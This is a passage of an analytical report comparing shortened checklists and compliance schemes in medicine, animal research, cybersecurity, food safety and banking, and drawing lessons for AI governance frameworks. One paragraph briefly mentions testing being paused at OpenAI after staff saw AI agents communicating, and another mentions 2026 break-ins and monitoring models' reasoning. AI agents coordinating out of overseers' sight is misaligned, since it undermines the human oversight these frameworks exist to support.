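The strongest evidence that adherence to a checklist can improve without better outcomes is a randomised trial in Uttar Pradesh, India. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 public health centres in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive a WHO checklist of 28 practices. Nurse coaches visited each of these centres about 42 times over eight months to encourage the staff and help them solve problems. The other centres carried on as usual.

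Independent observers watched births at 15 of the pairs and recorded 18 of the practices. After two months, staff at the centres with the checklist carried out 73% of these practices, compared with 42% at the centres without it. Four months after the coaching stopped, the figures were 62% and 44%. Use of the checklist on admission fell faster, from 57% of births at two months to 17% at twelve months.

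The researchers then followed up more than 157,000 births and counted how often the mother or baby died, or the mother had a serious complication, within seven days. The rate was 15.1% with the checklist and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval barely includes the 15% relative reduction the researchers had hoped for, and their best estimate is a reduction of 1%. Under the break-even formula, a 1.7-fold rise in completion should have raised the benefit by the same factor.

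Semrau and colleagues reject the idea that the practices are useless, since each is supported by its own evidence, which for hand-washing dates back to the 1840s. They suggest several other explanations.

Adherence may not have risen enough where it mattered. Even with the checklist, staff washed their hands properly in only 35% of births. They placed 79% of newborns against the mother's skin but kept only 19% there for an hour. They also measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulphate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Likewise, a dangerous-capability test may lead to no action if the framework sets no threshold for it.

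Staff may also have lacked skills and supplies. The programme provided no clinical training, money or equipment apart from paper copies of the list. Coaches were supposed to help centres obtain what they needed from the existing health system, which was short of resources. A midwife whom the checklist reminds to treat a haemorrhage still needs to know how to do it and have the drug available. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers mostly did not measure skills or the quality of supplies.

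Other causes lay outside the delivery room, including the mothers' health and nutrition, their care during pregnancy, and the hospitals that received the most difficult cases. Staff may also have behaved better while observers were watching. But the effect on patients was no different at centres with observers, so observation can't be the full explanation.

### A checklist for reporting animal experiments

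Scientists who experiment on animals often leave out details that readers need to judge the results, such as whether they assigned the animals to groups at random. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper should contain. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 1,000 journals have endorsed them, but most papers still left out some of the listed details. It cites surveys in which only 30% to 40% of papers gave details of randomisation and fewer than 10% justified the number of animals.

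Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a direct request would help. In 2015 the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. It handled one as usual and asked authors in the other to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had addressed each item. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Trained reviewers who did not know each paper's group then scored the 672 accepted papers on 38 requirements.

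No paper in either group met all 38 requirements. The median paper met 39.5% of the applicable requirements in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. Yet 91% of the authors in the checklist group submitted a completed form, so a journal that measured compliance by counting forms would have greatly overstated it.

Only one requirement improved significantly. The share of papers that properly described how the animals were kept, such as their food, temperature and lighting, was 74% in the checklist group and 52% in the other. An author can add these details at submission, but by then it is too late to randomise the animals or work out how many were needed. Hair and colleagues therefore suggest that a request at submission may come too late, and they favour shorter lists and editorial checks.

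Shortening the checklist alone might not have achieved much either. The reviewers looked separately at four basics: randomisation, blinding (keeping the people who measure results unaware of which animals had the treatment), the sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals. Only 0.9% of papers in the checklist group and 1.5% in the other group reported all four, so very few would have met even a checklist limited to these items.

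Percie du Sert and colleagues revised the guidelines in 2020 and divided them into an "Essential 10" and a "Recommended Set" of eleven more items. They had asked experts from 19 countries to rank the items by how much each helps a reader judge whether findings are reliable. Journals are supposed to enforce the essential items first and add the others over time. The guidelines keep every item in the meantime, so the approach resembles the Berkeley profile's list of priorities more than Australia's condensed text.

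Housing, pain relief and adverse events all went into the Recommended Set rather than the Essential 10, because they matter more to the animals than to the reliability of the results. Experts who ranked the items by animal welfare would probably have chosen a different ten. Most items in the Essential 10 have several parts, so a paper has to meet about twenty separate requirements to satisfy them all.

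The main argument for the split, from Percie du Sert and colleagues, is that journals can't currently verify every item but can manage ten. This is a better argument for shortening than the usual one about busy readers. *PLOS ONE* received about 44,000 submissions a year at the time of the trial, and the request alone added three days to the median time a manuscript spent in its editorial office.

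Some evidence supports this view. Reporting improved at journals that introduced a shorter checklist and more editorial follow-up together, so it is unclear how much the shorter list contributed. The Essential 10 does not seem to have had its own trial. *Machine perfusion of the liver and in vivo animal models*, a later review, still scores papers against the full guidelines and finds an average of 38.4 out of 78 points.

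### Which claims the studies test

Most of these researchers asked whether a list helps, and did not vary its length.

| Study | Comparison | Did length vary? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 19 items against no list | No | Adherence and outcome |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after near-universal adoption of a surgical checklist | No | Outcome |
| SURPASS, as described by Jenkins | Nearly 100 items against usual care | No | Completion and outcome |
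| Storesund and colleagues | WHO list with and without eight further lists | Yes | Completion and outcome |
| Semrau and colleagues | 28 items and coaching against usual care | No | Adherence and outcome |
| Hair and colleagues | A request to complete a long checklist against no request | No | Completion |

None of these studies tested whether organisations are more willing to adopt a short list. The WHO list spread quickly and the longer SURPASS list spread slowly, which suggests that they are, but the WHO also had far more influence than a group of Dutch hospitals. Completion rates in the Norwegian study were higher for the shorter list, though staff also knew that list better. The same study offers weak evidence that the longer list does more good.

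### Teamwork and training

Some supporters of checklists would say that length doesn't matter, because lists work by changing how a team behaves. Before the WHO pilot, none of the eight hospitals held formal team briefings. The checklist made everyone stop, introduce themselves and discuss the patient. This could explain why complications fell at hospital 1, where staff were already carrying out the measured steps. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which such team practices were associated with rates of death and complications up to 80% lower.

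On this view, Ontario's policy failed because it required hospitals to report on a checklist but not to train their teams. Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the WHO pilot, the studies with large effects either included extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks. For instance, *Thirty-day outcomes support implementation of a surgical safety checklist* describes three one-hour training sessions for teams that then used a checklist.

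The evidence for training is mixed, however. Ninety-seven of Ontario's 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the list, though these efforts were not standardised. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Among the programme's 6,935 patients, deaths did not fall (0.9% before, 1% after), although infections after bowel surgery halved. The Indian trial had far more coaching than most hospitals could afford.

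Patient Safety Solutions asks "who cares?" whether the list or the change in culture deserves the credit. A hospital that introduces both may not need to know, but the answer matters a great deal to someone who plans to copy only the list. If most of the benefit comes from the conversation, an AI framework that copies the format of a surgical checklist but has one compliance officer fill it in alone loses most of that benefit. At OpenAI, a short briefing between the staff who had seen agents communicating and the leaders who resumed testing in July 2026 might have helped more than another written requirement.

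### What carries over to AI frameworks

Evidence supported every practice on the childbirth checklist before the list was written. Both that checklist and the surgical one prompt trained people to do things they already know how to do. Some of a deployer's duties are similar. The insurer with a website chatbot knows how to tell customers they are talking to a machine and how to pass them on to a person, so a short list may be all it needs for those steps. Nobody has comparable evidence about which safeguards prevent loss of control, or at what level of capability a developer should stop. An editor shortening a frontier-model framework therefore has to rely largely on judgement, without an equivalent of the infection rates that can guide cuts to a surgical guideline.

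AI researchers will also find it harder to learn from results. More than 200,000 operations were not enough to settle whether Ontario's checklists saved lives. There are only a few frontier developers to study, and nobody wants to wait for the worst outcomes. Regulators will therefore tend to measure adherence or count completed forms. The Indian trial shows that adherence can be a poor measure of what a checklist is meant to achieve, and the *PLOS ONE* trial shows the same of completed forms.

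Small companies are particularly likely to lack the necessary skills and equipment. A short framework appeals most to a firm with no specialists, but such a firm may be unable to test a chatbot for bias or judge a supplier's evidence even after reading that it should. It would also need a testing tool or outside help.

Medical checklists also add to what hospitals already do. Surgeons using the WHO list still had their training, professional rules and the full guidelines, and none of these studies removed such supports. The studies therefore provide no evidence that a short AI framework could safely replace a long one. They are more relevant to a short list that a company uses alongside the full text.

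The timing of the WHO checklist may be its most useful feature to copy. Surgical teams use it at three fixed moments, when the right people are in the room and can still stop. Australia's 2025 guidance sets no such moment for dangerous-capability tests. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the pause before an incision would be a check before starting a large training run, giving staff access to a new model, or releasing one. Some decisions, such as the choice of a risk threshold, have to come even earlier. A company that first chooses its threshold after seeing the test results is in much the same position as the scientists who received the ARRIVE checklist after finishing their experiments.

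## Field studies and surveys of shortened compliance schemes

Small firms must manage cybersecurity and food hygiene without a hospital's trained staff, so they resemble most AI deployers more closely than surgical teams do. Governments and industry bodies have offered these firms reduced sets of requirements for years.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. To earn a certificate, an organisation needs five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation completes a self-assessment, which its board signs off and an assessor verifies. For the "Plus" version, assessors also test its systems.

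The government chose the five controls based on its security experts' investigations of break-ins at several large organisations. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that one or more of the five would have stopped the attackers from getting further. The government already had broader advice in its *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, which also covers matters such as staff education.

In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues at Lancaster University then took a new random sample of 200 software vulnerabilities from a public list and assessed on paper whether the controls would protect a firm against each. They judged that the controls would fully deal with 131 (66%), partly deal with 61, and do nothing about 8.

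Such, Ciholas and colleagues also modelled the networks of four small firms, including a web developer and a hotel. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, they report that 137 of the vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 95 of these (69%), partly dealt with 40, and did not address the other 2.

The British government prefers the 2015 report's figure of 99%, which counts partial protection as success. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would be safe only after the software's maker had released a fix, so two-thirds is a better estimate of coverage.

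Even that figure applies only to remote attacks with widely available tools. Such and his colleagues left out phishing, dishonest employees and attackers who pick a particular target. The 91.7% for the twelve transport controls was also calculated after some requirements had been excluded. Such and his colleagues also assumed that firms would apply the controls almost perfectly. In the break-even formula, this means they estimated coverage and effectively set completion at 100%.

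### Who gets certified

Certification has grown quickly, from 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* gives totals of 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates for the year to March 2025, an increase of 19%. But in 2022–23 small firms were still much less likely than large ones to have a certificate, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from a consultancy.

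| Size of firm | Share of all basic certificates | Share of UK firms this size with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 35% | 0.2% |
| 10 to 49 | 34% | 3.8% |
| 50 to 249 | 20% | 12.6% |
| 250 or more | 11% | 30.8% |

The scheme has only five controls, yet after nearly a decade it had certified fewer than one in 25 firms with 10 to 49 staff. The table understates the scheme's influence, because some firms use the controls without paying for a certificate. In DSIT's survey, 13% of organisations that had never been certified had used the published guidance.

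Certified organisations most often gave government contracts as their main reason for joining (35%), and a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required a certificate. Customers' demands therefore drove a good deal of the growth, and it is hard to tell how much the scheme's short length contributed. A short AI framework that no customer or regulator asks for might spread much more slowly.

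### Does certification make firms safer?

The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. They asked for opinions rather than trying to count the attacks the scheme had prevented, because attacks may be rare and firms are reluctant to disclose them. 82% of the users were confident that the controls protected them.

Opinions are weak evidence here, because organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their security as those with one. Users thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certification. If they were right, the certificate changed little, though DSIT suspects they were overconfident. Some users said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

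Insurance claims are closer to a real outcome. DSIT cites an NCSC finding, based on 2022 data, that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page now gives the figure as 92%.

Careful firms may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to avoid break-ins. Suppose that certification does nothing, that careful firms make 2 claims per 100 policies, and that careless ones make 14. If every certified firm is careful and two-thirds of the others are careless, the others average 10 claims per 100, and certified firms make 80% fewer. Selection could therefore explain the whole difference, but only if careless firms claimed about seven times as often as careful ones. I think the controls probably reduce claims, though nobody has measured by how much.

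The break-even formula does not settle whether firms that start with a short list go on to do more. Among certificate holders, 76% said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls, and some had gone on to ISO 27001, the longer international standard for managing information security. This is encouraging, although firms keen on security would probably have done so without the scheme.

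The evaluators also found 53 organisations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a firm can run a certified management system and still neglect basic protections. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI, so a short list of concrete steps could help even a company already certified to it.

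### A subset of 153 safeguards

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes 153 safeguards and marks 56 of them (37%) as the starting point. It calls this subset Implementation Group 1 and considers it a minimum for every enterprise.

To estimate their value, the organisation compared its safeguards with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. It drew on 35 sources of threat data, as an interview in Tripwire's *Behind the Community Defense Model with the Center for Internet Security* explains, and looked at five common types of attack. The Center for Internet Security (2021) reports these results for the 56 safeguards:

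| Type of attack | Share of its techniques that the 56 safeguards defend against |
|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Misuse by insiders | 86% |

The Center for Internet Security puts the figure for all 153 safeguards at about 86%. That figure is for the whole catalogue of techniques, while those in the table are only for techniques used in each type of attack, so comparing them does not show that the other 97 safeguards add almost nothing.

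The share of techniques covered also differs from the share of attacks stopped. Most attacks take several steps, and blocking one may be enough to stop them. If an attack needed three techniques picked at random, safeguards that covered 77% of all techniques would have a 1 − 0.23³, or about 99%, chance of covering at least one of the three. But attackers don't pick at random, and one who knows which techniques a firm has blocked will use the others, so the real protection could be much lower than 99%, or even than 77%.

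The estimate also shows how a coverage score can mislead an editor. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* points out that some of the 56 safeguards, such as keeping a software inventory, may not be listed as defences in the catalogue. A firm still needs them, because it can't update software it doesn't know it has. An editor who kept only the safeguards that block a listed technique might delete the inventory and weaken several other safeguards.

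The payment-card industry shortens its security requirements according to a business's role. A shop that leaves all handling of card numbers to a payment company can fill in a short self-assessment form, while one that stores card numbers has to complete a much longer one. If the first shop begins storing card numbers, it can no longer use the short form. This is a good model for AI, since a firm that starts training frontier models should likewise no longer be allowed to use the deployers' version. Australia's *Foundations* sets no such condition. However, comparing thefts at the two kinds of shop would not show whether shorter forms work better, because a shop that holds no card numbers has less to steal.

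### Testing a short list against incidents

Experts chose the Cyber Essentials list by testing it against attacks. For the CIS subset, the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Introduces v2.0 of the CIS Community Defense Model* explains that experts sorted the safeguards by cost and difficulty, and that the list already existed when it was compared with attack techniques. The comparison is still valuable because it gives a firm that stops at the subset's 56 safeguards some idea of what it remains exposed to.

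No comparable test supports the short AI texts examined earlier. The National AI Centre says that Australia's practices draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, among other sources, and the twelve transport controls come from three existing texts. A drafter who works this way can show that a short list resembles longer ones, but not that the longer ones would have prevented any particular failure.

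Researchers could apply the Lancaster method to deployers fairly cheaply. They would collect 200 incidents in which a company's use of AI harmed someone, such as a chatbot that gave false advice or a hiring tool that rejected applicants unfairly. Two reviewers would then independently judge whether each practice in *Foundations* would have prevented the harm if the company had followed it. Their judgments would provide a coverage figure for the break-even formula and identify practices that never seem to help.

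The method works less well for frontier developers. The break-ins of 2026 provide some cases, and a test against them would favour isolating test environments and monitoring models' reasoning. But no incident has yet involved the worst outcomes these developers worry about, so a list chosen only from past incidents could omit tests for biological weapons. Cyber Essentials has a milder version of this problem, since its designers aimed it at common attacks and advise organisations that face more advanced ones to do more.

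### Food safety for small kitchens

European law requires food businesses to base their procedures on the HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) system. A business following its seven principles identifies what could make food unsafe, finds the stages at which it can prevent this, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors those stages, decides what to do when one doesn't meet its limit, checks that the system works, and keeps records. A factory can employ someone to do this, but the owner of a small café may find it very difficult.

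Britain's Food Standards Agency produced a pack called Safer Food, Better Business. Hyndburn Borough Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)* says the agency developed it with more than 50 local authorities, along with small caterers, retailers and other experts, and that it differs from the traditional seven-point system. Trafford Council's *Food Safety Management Systems* describes four topics: cooking, cleaning, chilling and cross-contamination. The owner completes "safe methods" sheets before opening. The Food Standards Agency explains that the owner then fills in a diary every day, noting anything that went wrong.

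The pack shortens the work without removing the legal duty. The agency and its partners have already done most of the hazard analysis, and the café owner only has to apply the results. This works because small kitchens are so alike. Undercooked chicken is dangerous for the same reason in all of them, and the same precautions prevent the danger.

Many deployers of AI are alike too, so a regulator could work out once how an insurer's website chatbot is likely to go wrong, then give every insurer a sheet of tests to run and a log to keep. Frontier developers cannot rely on a shared analysis, because each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

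The number of kitchens that use the pack would be a poor guide to the appeal of short texts, because caterers must have some food safety system and the Food Standards Agency tells them that completing the pack will help them demonstrate compliance and get a better hygiene rating. Hygiene ratings would be an awkward measure of the pack's effect, because conscientious owners are likely both to keep the diary and to run cleaner kitchens. The agency's *FSA baseline study with SME food businesses 2015* (2015) surveyed 252 small firms, using a sample modelled on one from an earlier evaluation of the packs. To isolate the pack's effect, researchers would need to compare similar kitchens, some using the pack and others a full HACCP system, and count food poisoning cases or measure contamination directly.

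### Simple and complex rules for banks

Banking provides the strongest case that a simple rule can beat a complex one. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners lose first when its assets fall in value. Regulators can compare it with those assets in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The risk-weighted ratio counts an asset for more if it seems riskier, and large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk. Suppose a bank has £3 billion of capital, £60 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero, and £40 billion of mortgages with a weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are £20 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 15%, which looks comfortable. But its leverage ratio is only 3%, so it would fail if its assets lost slightly more than 3% of their value.

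In 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director of financial stability, argued that regulators relied too much on complicated measures. Kwak (2012) explains that Haldane called his paper "The Dog and the Frisbee" because a dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule. Rogers, in *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane*, reports that Haldane examined 100 of the world's most active banks as they stood at the end of 2006, 37 of which later needed public aid. Simple measures of capital were better than the more complicated risk-weighted ones at predicting which banks would get into trouble, and measures based on market prices were best.

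A later Bank of England paper, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), supports him with some qualifications. It reports that simple indicators "often" beat complex ones at predicting which banks failed in the crisis. In the journal version, Aikman et al. give the leverage ratio and the loan-to-deposit ratio as examples. They also tested short decision trees, which consist of a few yes-or-no questions answered in turn, and found they did about as well as statistical models that need much more information.

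Aikman and his co-authors expect simple methods to do best when data are scarce and when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. A complex model fitted to a few quiet years may learn patterns that were particular to those years and fail to predict a disaster. Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. If so, a short rule might work better than a long one even for a developer with unlimited time.

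The evidence from other periods is less clear. The two ratios predicted American bank failures around 1990 about equally well over periods of up to two years, but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer ones.

### Gaming a simple measure

Supporters of simple rules say such rules are harder to game. Critics reply that a bank facing only a leverage limit would soon learn to exploit it. The limit requires the same capital for a safe government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank can sell bonds, make risky loans and earn more without breaking the rule. It can also move some of its risks off its balance sheet. American banks had to report a leverage ratio before 2008, and several still came close to collapse.

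Haldane's evidence doesn't fully answer this objection. In 2006 many of the world's large banks were managing their risk-weighted ratios to satisfy regulators, while fewer had a binding leverage limit. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because most banks had no reason to manipulate it. If regulators made it the main target, it might become as uninformative as the measure it replaced. The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* summarises Haldane's similar point that complex rules can lead people "to manage to the rules", but simple rules could easily have the same effect.

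After the crisis, international regulators added a leverage limit and kept the risk weights. Suppose a regulator requires capital of at least 3% of total assets and at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. A bank whose assets have an average risk weight below 50% reaches the leverage limit first, while a bank with a higher average reaches the risk-weighted limit first. A bank that games one measure is therefore more likely to run into the other. The simple rule acts as a check on the complicated one, and a short AI list might do the same for a full framework.

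Capital also absorbs losses whatever causes them, and few AI requirements work so broadly. A test for help with biological weapons, for example, does nothing about a model that breaks into other companies' computers. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the ability and duty to stop a model, which can limit many kinds of harm if someone notices the danger in time. By Haldane's logic, an editor who could keep only one of the eight test items should consider that one first.

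AI law already has one simple numerical measure, the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. A developer could evade it by training a capable model with slightly less computing power, which is one reason to also test what models can do.

### What Australian organisations say they do

Australia has unusually good survey data on AI frameworks from the Responsible AI Index, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant runs and the National AI Centre sponsors. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports that an average of 78% of 413 decision makers agreed with statements about how ethically their organisations used AI, while only 29% had carried out the matching practices. People often cite these figures as evidence of hypocrisy.

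Some of the gap comes from how Fifth Quadrant matched statements with practices. It paired "Our AI systems comply with relevant privacy and security regulations" with having reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems, but a company could obey every privacy law and have no vulnerability to report. Other pairs are fairer, such as the one that matches a claim that leaders are accountable for AI with having clearly designated roles.

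The following year's survey, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), is more useful because it recorded which frameworks organisations had in place. It covers 418 organisations with at least 20 staff, all using or introducing AI. They answered in April and May 2025, before the government replaced its ten guardrails with six practices.

| Framework or standard | Organisations that said they had it in place |
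|---|---|
| Australia's AI Ethics Principles | 46% |
| The organisation's own standards or guidelines | 43% |
| ISO standard for AI management systems | 36% |
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard (ten guardrails) | 33% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 17% |
| None | 6% |

A third is surprisingly high for a voluntary text with 116 requirements that had been out for only seven months. Its length evidently did not stop many organisations from claiming to use it. It is less certain what they meant by having it "in place", because the survey relied on self-reports.

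The survey also covered 45 practices based on the guardrails. From the averages that Fifth Quadrant gives for four groups of organisations, I estimate that the typical organisation had carried out about 14 of them, or 32%. If I use that as a rough completion rate, adoption times completion for the old standard was 0.33 × 0.32, or about 0.11. For a shorter text with 60% coverage to break even, that product would have to reach 0.18. Raising completion from 32% to 53% would be enough on its own, as would raising adoption from 33% to 55%.

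Organisations that had adopted the standard probably completed more of it than the average, which raises the completion rate the short text needs. If they had completed half of the standard, they would have to complete 83% of the short text to make up for the cuts without new users. It is possible for deployers to reach either this target or the lower one based on the average, and the old standard clearly left plenty of room for improvement.

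Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) concludes that smaller organisations need alternatives better suited to them because they score lower. But the gap is modest. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff had carried out an average of 13 of the 45 practices, compared with 16 for those with at least 1,000 staff. If a lack of time or specialists were the main obstacle, the largest organisations should have done far better. A shorter text may therefore raise completion by less than its supporters hope.

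Some of the results are worrying for anyone who wants to shift developers' duties to their customers. About two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had checked a vendor's claims about the performance of a model whose workings they couldn't inspect. Even if all of that 21% used outside vendors, fewer than a third of vendors' customers had made the check. Confidence was also a poor guide to practice, since 58% felt highly confident about human control of their AI systems but only 23% had put specific oversight measures in place.

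### Uptake since Australia shortened its guidance

No published survey appears to measure how many organisations have taken up the six practices since October 2025, or whether they complete more of them than they did of the ten guardrails. Australia is a natural place to study this because it has a baseline from only a few months before the change.

The closest evidence comes from an online self-assessment that nearly 250 organisations completed. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 out of 100, almost the same as the 43 in the 2025 index, and treats the match as a sign that 44 is about right for the whole country. But scores were more spread out in the self-assessment, with 31% of organisations in the lowest of four groups and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the index. Organisations also chose whether to take part, and the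 results do not show which of them used the new guidance.

Leaver (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports on a government survey of small and medium-sized firms from December 2025 to February 2026. *Foundations* was already available by then, but the survey did not cover it. About half of the firms using AI checked its output before it could affect customers. Fewer told customers about their use of AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns. Leaver also found that 19% of firms did not know how to use AI in their business, and she calls for practical guidance on where to begin. *Foundations* either had not reached these firms or did not meet their needs.

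The National AI Centre's *AI adoption tracker* includes data on responsible AI practices, which could be compared over time. Any change would be hard to attribute to the guidance, because firms were also gaining experience with AI. In the 2025 index, firms with more than four years of AI experience scored 12 points higher than newer users.

Fifth Quadrant could fill part of the gap by repeating its 2025 question with the new guidance on the list. With about 418 organisations in each survey, a rise from 33% to roughly 40% would be distinguishable from chance. If completion stayed the same, a text with 60% coverage would need 55% adoption to make up for what it leaves out, and a rise that large would be easy to detect. The survey should also ask which of the two versions each organisation uses and which practices it has carried out, since an organisation that has read only *Foundations* could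 truthfully say that it has the guidance in place.
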